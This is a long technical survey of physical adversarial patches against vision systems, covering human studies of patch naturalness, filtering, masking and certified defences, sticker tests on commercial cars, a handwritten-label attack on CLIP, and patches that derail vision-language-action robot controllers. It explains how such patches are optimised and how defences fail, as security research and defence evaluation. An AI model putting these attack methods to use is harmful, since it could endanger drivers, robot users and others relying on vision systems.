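Claims that a patch looks natural often rest on the researchers' own opinion. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 included no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

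Studies that involve people ask them different questions. Doan and colleagues showed 250 people nine patches without any surrounding scene and asked them to vote for each one that looked natural. The flower patches got 90.0% of the possible votes, patches made by the 2017 method 12.0%, and Karmon and colleagues' patches 0.4%. Another 250 people saw three generated flowers mixed with three photographs of real flowers. The generated flowers got 89.6% of the possible votes and the real ones 97.2%, so people rejected the generated flowers almost four times as often (10.4% against 2.8%).

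Duan and colleagues showed 130 people whole pictures, one at a time, and asked them to label each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". People chose "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time for the team's own camouflage, 77.3% for faint noise spread over the whole image, and 19.0% for the 2017 patch. The test used only adversarial pictures, so it is unclear how often people would have called an unaltered photograph natural.

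Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to pick the four most natural of 16 patches, so an average patch would get votes from 25% of them. Their best patch got votes from 75.6%, while others got almost none. This kind of test can only rank patches against each other, because someone who finds all 16 strange must still choose four.

People who rank images by naturalness can also favor attractive ones. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), on patches against detectors, 114 people ranked patches and real images by naturalness, and some ranked the generated patches above the real images. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), also on detectors, converts votes into a score from 0 to 100. Scores from such different procedures can't be compared.

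The closest thing to a test of noticing comes from Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*. They use a chain of GANs, trained on a single photograph, to make a patch that blends into that photograph. Each patch covers less than 2% of the picture. They then asked people to mark every picture in a set of 20 in which they noticed a synthetic patch, and collected 102 answer sheets. The table also includes PS-GAN, an earlier GAN method, and grades for natural appearance from a separate group, where 4 is best:

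| Picture | Marked as containing a patch | Appearance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 12.2% | 3.55 |
| Patch by Bai and colleagues | 37.0% | 3.08 |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.9% | 1.91 |
| 2017 patch | 93.6% | 1.55 |

People marked 12.2% of the untouched photographs, so some of the other marks must be false alarms too. If *h* is the share of patched pictures marked and *f* the share of untouched ones, a simple correction for guessing is

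$$\frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

By this calculation, people in the test noticed Bai and colleagues' blended patches about 28% of the time and the ordinary 2017 patch 93% of the time.

*IAP* (2025) reports an even lower figure for patches designed to be invisible. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of pictures, one clean and one attacked, and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both adversarial". They identified the attacked picture only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another kind of patch. Random guessing would score 25%, so most people must have answered "both clean". That shows the patches didn't arouse suspicion, but people forced to choose between left and right might have done better than chance.

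### A benchmark for naturalness

Li and colleagues built the PAN benchmark to compare physical attacks under the same conditions. It covers camouflage on vehicles rather than stickers beside objects. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of cars with five kinds of attack, ordinary car painting or no alteration, varying the background, light, distance and viewing angle. Each of 126 participants viewed 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated them from 1 to 5, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

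The most natural attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered cars. Duan and colleagues' camouflage was one of the five attacks tested, so it scored well below unaltered cars here, although it had passed as natural four times out of five in their own test. The simulated scenes may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to 35%. Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The ranking could also change, as when an attack called UPC scored higher than Duan and colleagues' camouflage overall but lower at 10 metres. A researcher who tests only one view could therefore, even unintentionally, pick one that favours their own attack.

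The eye tracker measured human saliency directly. People rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. The DAS attack was meant to avoid drawing human attention, but Li and colleagues found no gaze pattern that distinguished it from the other attacks.

Human studies are slow, so researchers want a program that predicts the ratings. Structural similarity, which Guesmi and colleagues used for their artwork patches, had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with people's ratings in PAN (1 would be perfect agreement). Li and colleagues trained a network on the ratings, and its correlation was 0.75 on the simulated pictures but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

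The method that Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* is further removed from human observers. They train camouflage using a model of human preferences, and built the data for that model with the help of AI systems that process both images and text. Such a model may be useful for training, but a good score from it is weak evidence of how people would judge the camouflage, especially when the attack was optimised for that score.

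### Would a passer-by notice?

A high naturalness rating doesn't show that a passer-by would overlook the patch. People who vote for a flower patch are judging whether it looks like a flower, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers may look out of place in some scenes. In Bai and colleagues' study, people marked patches less often when their appearance was rated higher, but those patches were made to match their backgrounds. The same may not hold for a natural-looking picture that doesn't suit its surroundings.

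Bai and colleagues make each patch for one picture, so they can copy the colours and texture behind it. A universal patch has to work in any scene and can't match them all, so the best its maker can do is choose something that people are used to seeing in many places, such as a sticker or a printed T-shirt.

The study results could also overstate or understate how often passers-by would notice a patch. Bai and colleagues' participants knew that some pictures contained patches and were looking for them, unlike most people walking past a table. But someone who passes the same table every day sees it from many angles and may notice that something is new. A real sticker also has edges and a shine that a pasted image lacks.

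A direct test would put a printed patch in a real room or street, let people go about their business, and ask them afterwards what they had seen. None of the human studies above did this. The test would also need an ordinary sticker of the same size in the same place for comparison, because people might notice any new sticker.

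## Defences against patches and what they guarantee

Adversarial training is the usual way to harden a network, but most of it uses only faint changes, typically at most 8 levels out of 255 for each pixel value. A patch changes few pixels but can change each one by up to 255 levels, so this training does not cover patched pictures.

A patch still falls outside the bound when the change is measured by L2 distance. On an image 224 pixels wide, changing every value by 8 levels gives a distance of 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100. A patch 32 pixels wide covers only 2% of that image, but changing each of its 3,072 values by 128 levels gives a distance of about 7,100.

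Any resistance to patches is therefore a side effect of this training. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a person detector trained against changes of up to 8 levels. Its average precision was 96.0 on unaltered pictures and at least 93.3 under two attacks that use faint changes. A universal patch on each person cut it to 55.5, and a larger patch shaped to fit a T-shirt cut it to 9.6.

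### Filtering out busy texture

An undisguised patch is full of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a defender can look for these and suppress them before the classifier runs. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, do this in blocks 15 pixels wide. ("Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the rate of change used in training.) Their program scales the differences to run from 0 to 1 and picks out blocks where the average exceeds 0.1. There it multiplies each pixel value by

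$$1 - \lambda g$$

where *g* is the scaled difference at that pixel and λ is 2.3. The factor can't fall below zero. A pixel with a value of 200 and a *g* of 0.3 becomes 62, and any pixel with a *g* above about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested the filter on 1,000 pictures in which a patch covering 10% of the image had caused Inception v3 to classify it as "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. The filter restored the correct label on 90.5% of them, compared with 45% for JPEG compression. The filter also reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%.

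The 90.5% is higher than the filtered network's accuracy on clean images, so those 1,000 images must have been easier than average. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) reported only 53.9% for the same filter against patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image.

An attacker who knows about a filter can train the patch with the filter in place, which favours patterns that survive filtering. Naseer and colleagues tried one such attack, and their filter held up better than its rivals. But *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that Chiang and colleagues later found the filter ineffective against attackers who knew the defence and the network. Defences without proofs have often failed against such attackers.

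Zhang and colleagues look for patterns at several scales instead of one. Their method, spectral decomposition, takes each two-by-two block of grey values, with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, and computes three differences:

$$\frac{a+b-c-d}{2}, \qquad \frac{a-b+c-d}{2}, \qquad \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

All three differences are zero for a plain block. For a checkerboard of 1 and 0, the third is 1. The program also records (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/2 for each block, then repeats the calculation on those numbers to measure patterns twice as wide. It blurs any area where the differences are too large, then passes the picture to the detector trained against faint changes.

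Zhang and colleagues tested this combination against three attacks that took the defence into account. The most effective attack left average precision at 88.0 for the ordinary patch, compared with 55.5 for the trained detector alone. The filter did less well with a normally trained detector, where a low-contrast patch, limited to a narrow band of grey values, cut average precision to 58.8.

The argument for the combination is that a patch with too little contrast for the filter to detect must change the image only faintly, and the training covers faint changes. However, the proof shows only the converse, that faint changes produce little contrast. A plain grey square has no contrast except at its edges, yet it can change the pixels it replaces by 100 levels or more. The combination therefore has no guarantee. All these tests used person detectors rather than classifiers.

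### Finding the patch and repainting the picture

Chen and colleagues identify a universal patch by checking whether it still works in other photographs:

1. Their program, Jujutsu, maps how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's answer, averages the map over neighbouring pixels, and draws a box around the peak. The box covers about 20% of the picture.
2. It copies the contents of the box into two other photographs, in the places that affect their labels least.
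3. If the classifier now gives both photographs the same label as the original picture, the program treats the box as a patch.
4. It blanks out some or all of the box, and an image generator fills the gap to match the surroundings. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the program treats the alarm as false.

When Jujutsu repainted the whole box on ImageNet pictures, it detected 96.9% of patched pictures and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones. ResNet-50 then labelled 77.5% of the patched pictures correctly. That figure appears to count only pictures the network had labelled correctly before the attack. ResNet-50 was right on 74.2% of clean pictures, so the equivalent share of all test pictures would be about 57%.

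Chen and colleagues also printed the 2017 toaster sticker, put it beside a phone and filmed the scene. The sticker produced its target class in 80% of about 430 frames. Repainting half the box restored the correct label in 95.3% of the attacked frames. Repainting the whole box restored it in only 81.9%, because the generator had to fill in more of the picture.

An attacker could try to keep the patch away from the peak of the map. When Chen and colleagues trained patches to do this, the average success rate across four datasets fell from 99% to 4.9%. But they greatly simplified the attack because they estimated the full version would take 540 days on one dataset. Subramanya and colleagues had already trained patches that stayed dark on a different kind of heat map, so a stronger attack may be possible.

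Patches trained to survive partial repainting succeeded more often, between 28% and about 60% of the time, when Jujutsu repainted half the box. Jujutsu also had very limited success against untargeted attacks. A patch made for a single picture should also get past the copying test, because it would rarely change the labels of other photographs.

*PatchBlock* (2026), a lightweight defence for small devices, reports 68.7% accuracy on patched ImageNet images with ResNet-50, compared with 60% for Jujutsu. Jujutsu's own paper reports 77.5%, so these figures depend a lot on the test. PatchBlock doesn't come with a proof either.

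### Training on patches

A defender can also use patches in adversarial training. The aim is to find weights θ that keep the error low even under the worst universal patch ξ:

$$\min_\theta \max_\xi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta, F(x,\xi,r), y)\big]$$

Here *F* pastes the patch onto image *x* at a random position *r*, *y* is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error.

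Finding the worst patch takes the most computation, because the patch has to work across many images and positions. Brown and colleagues' notebook uses 500 updates to make one patch for one network. Every training step changes the network's weights, and so changes which patch is worst. A defender who made a new patch at every step of a 100,000-step training run would need 50 million patch updates.

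Metzen and colleagues avoid most of this computation with meta adversarial training, which reuses patches from earlier training steps. These patches are still a good starting point because each step changes the network only slightly. The method keeps a library of 1,000 patches, each with its own target class, so that they don't all exploit the same weakness. For each image, the program tries five patches, picks the one that causes the largest error and improves it over five steps. It trains the network on the result, then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

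They tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of images 64 pixels wide, with patches covering about 14% of the picture:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack starting from noise | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| One patch, updated once per step | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 53% |

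Testing with a single attack can be misleading. The network in the third row looks fairly robust when the attacker's search starts from random noise, but its accuracy falls to 9% when the search starts from a piece of a real photograph. The 53% in the last row is much better, but it covers only the four attacks that Metzen and colleagues tried.

Defending against patches for many target classes can also be hard. Chen and colleagues used a simpler method to train networks against patches on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on patched pictures fell from 92.3% with one target class to 79.0% with five.

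### Covering the patch with masks

A certified defence replaces such tests with a proof. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier and assumes one square patch, anywhere in the picture, with any content. The defender has to know the largest size the patch could be.

The defence covers parts of the picture with blank squares, or masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch up to *p* pixels wide and *k* masks along each side, the step *s* between masks and the mask width *m* are

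$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an image 6 pixels wide, a patch 2 pixels wide and three masks. The step is 2 and each mask is 3 pixels wide. Numbering the pixels from 0 to 5, the masks cover pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5, with the last one shifted to end at the edge. A patch on pixels 0–1 or 1–2 fits under the first mask, one on 2–3 or 3–4 fits under the second, and one on 4–5 fits under the third.

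This works for any size. Neighbouring masks start at most *s* pixels apart, so some mask starts no more than *s* − 1 pixels before the patch does. That mask is *s* − 1 + *p* pixels wide, so it covers the whole patch.

In two dimensions, the small example has nine masks, each three pixels square. The defence uses them as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
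2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all of these answers match the answer under the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no answer passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

Suppose the picture shows a dog and has a toaster patch in its top left corner. Only the top left mask covers the patch completely. Suppose also that the attacker has arranged for the bottom right mask to produce "cat", to confuse the vote:

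| First mask | Answer | Answers with each second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Dog | Dog nine times | Return "dog" |
| Bottom right | Cat | Cat eight times, dog once | Reject "cat" |
| Each of the other seven | Toaster | Not needed | Most common answer |

"Toaster" gets seven votes in the first round, and "dog" and "cat" get one each, but the defence returns "dog". "Cat" fails because one of its nine second masks, the top left one, removes the patch.

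### Why agreement proves the answer safe

The proof needs one condition: the network must label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. With nine masks there are 45 pairs to check. Once a mask covers the patch completely, the patched picture is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the attacker has no influence on the answer. Each step of the procedure is then safe:

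- If all the answers in step 1 agree, they must be correct, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- Step 2 can't return a wrong answer, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
- Step 3 can't return a wrong answer either. If the most common answer were wrong, the mask that covers the patch would have disagreed with it in step 1. Every second mask would then have confirmed the correct label, and step 2 would have returned it.

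The proof holds even against attackers who know the defence and the network completely, however they made the patch. But the check requires a clean picture and its correct label, so it can be used to measure how well the defence does on a test set, not to guarantee the result for a new picture from a camera.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues tested the defence with 36 masks on the transformer ViT-B/16, which has a clean accuracy of 84.8% without it. For a patch covering 2% of the image, clean accuracy was 83.9% and certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that pass the check, was 62.1%. PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, managed 54.6% and 26.0%. The guarantee weakens as the patch grows:

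| Largest patch, as share of image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 pixels wide) | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 pixels wide) | 20.5% |

The other 37.9% of pictures in the 2% row include 16.1% that the network misclassifies even without a patch. The remaining 21.8% fail the check, but that doesn't mean a working patch exists for them.

The lower rows matter more for universal patches. Brown and colleagues' plain patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work reliably, so a guarantee against 2% patches wouldn't apply to it. Overestimating the patch size gradually reduces certified accuracy, while underestimating it voids the guarantee.

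Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet pictures, it fell from 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for a single 2% square and 45.8% for two 1% squares.

The defence took about 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. With fewer masks it took 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

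### When a mask hides the object

PatchCleanser works only if the network can still recognise the object under two masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that this condition rarely holds for normally trained networks on German road signs. With patches covering 2.4% of the image, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures for these networks. For one of them, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

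They then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. It also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy with the defence on from 96.1% to 93.7%.

Tests with actual patches showed a similar problem. On the normally trained ResNet-50, the masking defence lowered accuracy on patched signs from 76.6% to 74.6%. With the new training, the defended network reached 85.7%. Saxena and colleagues made the patches against the undefended networks, so an attacker who knew about the defence could probably reduce accuracy further.

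### Newer certificates and their cost

The highest recent figure for ImageNet comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image. The defence uses a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position six times. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

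The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every position, but not that this vote gives the right answer. For example, if there are 40 masks, six might cover the patch and three others might hide enough of it to stop it working. The correct label then gets nine votes and "toaster" gets 31. No label has exactly six votes, so the defence returns "toaster". The 75.5% is therefore not a proven minimum, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

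Nor is a single round necessarily cheap. By the formula in the paper, masks 48 pixels wide and patches 32 pixels wide require

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 classifications when all the answers agree, and at most 666 when they don't.

Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for Greedy Cutout, a 2023 training method that improves PatchCleanser by choosing which parts of the training pictures to hide. Its certified accuracy is the highest on ImageNet among these results that rely on PatchCleanser's proof.

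*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to certify a picture that may already contain a patch. If a defender runs PatchCleanser's check with the network's own answer in place of the correct label, a patched picture that fools the network always fails, because the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back. MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these pictures, provided that each contains at most one patch. It certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that fooled the network with patches 16 pixels wide (0.5% of the image's area).

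The extra masks lower ordinary certified accuracy, which was 39.5% for 2% patches, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor to check all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

Other work changes the guarantee. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that can give one picture several labels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the top *k* answers, and still does so for 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when patches are 96 pixels wide. If *k* is above 1, though, a targeted patch could still make the attacker's chosen class the top answer.

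### What disguise changes

A filter that looks for busy texture may miss a patch that looks like a flower or ordinary clothing. It may also flag photographs that have no patch, since real photographs contain busy texture too. NAPGuard, a detector trained on a collection of adversarial patches, was built to find natural-looking ones.

Zhang and colleagues added NAPGuard and both filters to their adversarially trained person detector, and designed each attack with the defence in mind. The table shows average precision, so a higher number means a better defence:

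| Attack | No added defence | Gradient smoothing | NAPGuard | Spectral decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 55.5 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 35.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| Clothing with an unrestricted pattern | 29.1 | 44.6 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Clothing in four camouflage colours | 39.6 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 54.6 |

The last two rows are the best comparison, because both patterns cover the clothing. Spectral decomposition adds 41 points against the unrestricted pattern but only 15 against the camouflage colours, while gradient smoothing adds about 16 and 5 points respectively. The disguise seems to greatly reduce the benefit of both filters. NAPGuard makes little difference in either row, but it was designed to find natural-looking patches rather than patterned clothes, so this isn't a fair test of its main purpose.

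Jujutsu should be less sensitive to disguise, because it searches for a region that changes the labels of other pictures, whatever that region looks like. Large patches could still be a problem, because Jujutsu's box covers about 20% of the picture, while Brown and colleagues' tie-dye patch had to cover about 35% to work reliably.

A certificate doesn't depend on a patch's appearance, because the proof allows any pixel values inside the patch. PatchCleanser's guarantee is the same for a flower, a tie-dye sticker or a square of random noise, as long as the patch fits within the assumed square. The guarantee also holds however the printer, lighting or camera alters the colours inside that square.

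Disguise can still help the attacker indirectly by making the patch larger. A square with the same area as the tie-dye patch would be about 133 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is already only 20.5% against a square 112 pixels wide.

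## What patches imply for vision systems in the physical world

Brown and colleagues meant the toaster sticker partly as a security warning. They conclude that "focusing only on defending against small perturbations is insufficient", and their argument has four premises:

1. Many systems act on images that no person has checked.
2. A person who notices a patch may take it for art.
3. An attacker can make a patch once and share it online for others to print.
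4. Large changes to one part of an image can break models hardened against small changes.

Only the premise about large changes concerns the models. If it is true, the conclusion follows for anyone who wants a robust classifier. The other three premises are reasons to think someone might attack a system this way.

### How well the premises hold up

Brown and colleagues didn't test their patch on a hardened network. They cite two studies of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, in which larger changes than those used in training fooled hardened networks. The workshop version says that existing defences are "unlikely to work" against patches, while the other version says only that they "may not be robust".

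This premise holds up well. The best evidence against it is the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that almost never output the class that Pintor and colleagues' patches targeted. But they made those patches on other networks, and the ResNet-50 still lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' hardened person detector also did much worse under a universal patch.

Many systems act without a person checking each image, but they can have other safeguards, such as comparing several frames, using a second sensor or leaving the decision to a driver. People may also see the scene even if they never see the images. The airport attack that Brown and colleagues imagined could work if nobody watches the camera feed, but a guard standing nearby might still stop a traveller with a large, strange sticker on their bag.

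The premise that people will mistake a patch for art has the least support, since Brown and colleagues did not show the patch to any observers. The main problem with it is that people can defeat a patch without understanding it, as when a cleaner peels off an odd sticker. Participants in Bai and colleagues' study noticed nearly all the 2017 patches, though they were looking for them.

A shared patch has to work on systems its maker never tested, and targeted patches often transfer poorly to other models. A defender can also download the patch and train a filter to recognise it. Shared patches are a greater threat when many products build on the same public model, because a patch made on that model may work on all of them.

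Disguise is unnecessary if nobody checks the images or sees the scene. Under the art premise, a plain patch is enough if people reliably ignore odd stickers, but a disguise helps the patch last longer if people sometimes remove them. Disguise also has some value when patches are shared, since guards may learn to recognise a popular sticker. The premise about large changes doesn't depend on disguise.

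### Testing patches on real cars

In the banana demonstration, a classifier labeled single photographs. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times from changing distances, and a detector has to find the sign in those pictures. The car may also use earlier detections. A patch that works in half the pictures could therefore fool the car almost always or almost never, depending on how the car combines the results.

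*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions, and that the attack needed no access to the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States.

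They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to hide the signs from the cars. They reproduced three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, and made each sticker using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software. They then drove towards each sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, three times per sticker. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

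Of the 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models, although they mostly counted individual frames rather than whole drives. Published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had fooled one commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four cars here. Eykholt and colleagues' method had a reported rate of 18.9%, yet one of its stickers worked in all three runs on one car.

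With only three runs per combination, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single combination, because 84 runs failed across 28 combinations.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too generous, because they counted all the cars sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four. (They list five possible brands to keep the tested ones anonymous.)

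### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

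| Car and sign | Stickers that worked | Car remembered the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memory can't fully explain why the stickers failed on all but one car. Car 1 did not keep the sign in memory, yet no sticker worked on it, and the one car on which stickers did work was one that kept the sign in memory. Poor transfer to detectors the stickers were not designed against is probably at least as important.

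Memory still matters for how researchers should measure success. To hide a sign from a car that remembers, an attack must work the whole way to the sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, an attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues express this by dividing the approach into *n* equal stretches. If $f_i$ is the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch *i*, the estimated success rates for the whole approach are

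$$\text{hiding: } \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{inventing: } 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The car has about *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign, where *d* is the distance at which it can normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. With five chances and an attack that works in half the frames, hiding the sign succeeds 3% of the time and inventing one succeeds 97%.

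By the same formula, driving at 5 mph made the attacker's task much harder. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, needs half a second to store it, and faces an attack that works in 90% of frames. At 30 mph, the car has about 4.5 chances to store the sign, and the attack hides it 62% of the time. At 5 mph, it has about 27 chances, and the rate falls to 6%. The parking garage results may therefore understate the risk at normal speeds.

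The formula also treats the chances as independent, but a sticker that fools the detector at one moment will probably fool it at the next, when the sticker is the same and the light is similar. Hiding a sign should therefore be somewhat easier than the formula suggests.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to printed attacks that they measured outdoors, with detectors the attacker had full access to:

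| Attack | Average over distances | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| A 2019 method | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| A 2022 method | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Against unfamiliar detectors, the 2019 method had an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign but 64.2% for making a detector report one that wasn't there. The toaster sticker is more like the second attack, because it makes the model report a chosen object that isn't there. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their 6.67% rate is weak evidence of how often a fake sign would work. They mention one 2024 study that tried a fake sign on a commercial car, a single Tesla model.

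### Use outside research

Researchers staged every patch attack described so far, so none is a case of malicious use. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists dangers that include misread traffic signs, wrong diagnoses from medical scans and defective products that pass inspection. It describes these as possible effects of attacks, not as incidents that have happened.

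Real attacks could be hard to recognise because, unless someone finds the patch, the system may seem to have made an ordinary mistake. Attackers also have simpler options, such as covering a stop sign.

### A printed word as a patch

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, can be attacked with a pen. It was trained on pictures and their captions, and consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers *z*, and the other turns a piece of text into a list $e_c$ of the same length. To classify a picture, the user supplies the class names as text, and CLIP scores each class *c* by how well the two lists match:

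$$s_c = \gamma \, \frac{z \cdot e_c}{\|z\|\,\|e_c\|}$$

where γ is a fixed scale. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so CLIP can match them better if it learns to read. In a well-known demonstration, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The label fits the definition of an adversarial patch because it is a visible, bounded image that someone adds on purpose to make the model give a wrong answer. It is also targeted, because the attacker chooses the answer by choosing the word. The definition does not require optimisation. CLIP's training had already linked the written word to the class, so the attacker did not need to search for a pattern. Casper and colleagues' natural photographs also worked as patches without pixel optimisation.

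Whether the label is universal depends on how often it works on other objects and backgrounds. The attacker used no training images, so every scene is new, but the label may still fail in some of them. A photograph of an iPod at the same size would be a useful control, as the photograph of a toaster was in 2017. It is also debatable whether the classifier's answer is wrong, as it is when a picture of a toaster sits beside a banana.

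Some evidence suggests that the attack works because the model recognises the printed words. Horiba and colleagues describe Dyslexify, a defence that switches off the parts of CLIP that pass information about text to the token used for classification. This makes CLIP more robust to printed words without retraining it. A network that was never trained to recognise text should be much less affected, so the attack is at most universal among models that can recognise it.

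A patch that is just a printed word is almost trivial to share, because anyone who can write the word can make the patch. It is also only partly disguised, because a label on an object looks ordinary but anyone who reads it can see which answer the attacker wants.

### Patches against robot controllers

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made universal patches for vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Each patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of a 224-pixel-wide image. The attack is untargeted, so any failed task counts as a success.

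They made the patches on OpenVLA, using its gradients, and then tested them on other models. The main part of their objective changes the model's internal description of the picture as much as possible:

$$\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|_1 + \lambda L_{con}$$

Here *f* gives the features the model extracts, *x* is the clean picture and $\tilde{x}$ is the patched one. The first term rewards a large change in the features, and $L_{con}$ rewards a change in their direction. Two more terms draw the model's attention to the patch and make its features resemble words such as "put" and "left" instead of the robot's instruction. During training, the program also adds faint noise that counteracts the patch, so that the patch doesn't depend on fragile effects.

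The table shows how often the robot completed its task in simulation:

| Model | No patch | Patch made with simulated data | Patch made with real-robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches work well on both OpenVLA-oft models, which build on OpenVLA. This supports the sharing premise for products built on the same model. But π0 has a different design and training data, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 8.5 points. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's rate by 4.8 points, so much of the effect on π0 might come from having any busy pattern in view. Lu and colleagues say that their patch "consistently transfers across models", which is hard to reconcile with the small drop for π0.

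Larger patches are more effective here too. With patches made from real-robot data, OpenVLA-oft completed 79.75% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the picture, but only 20.75% when it covered 10%.

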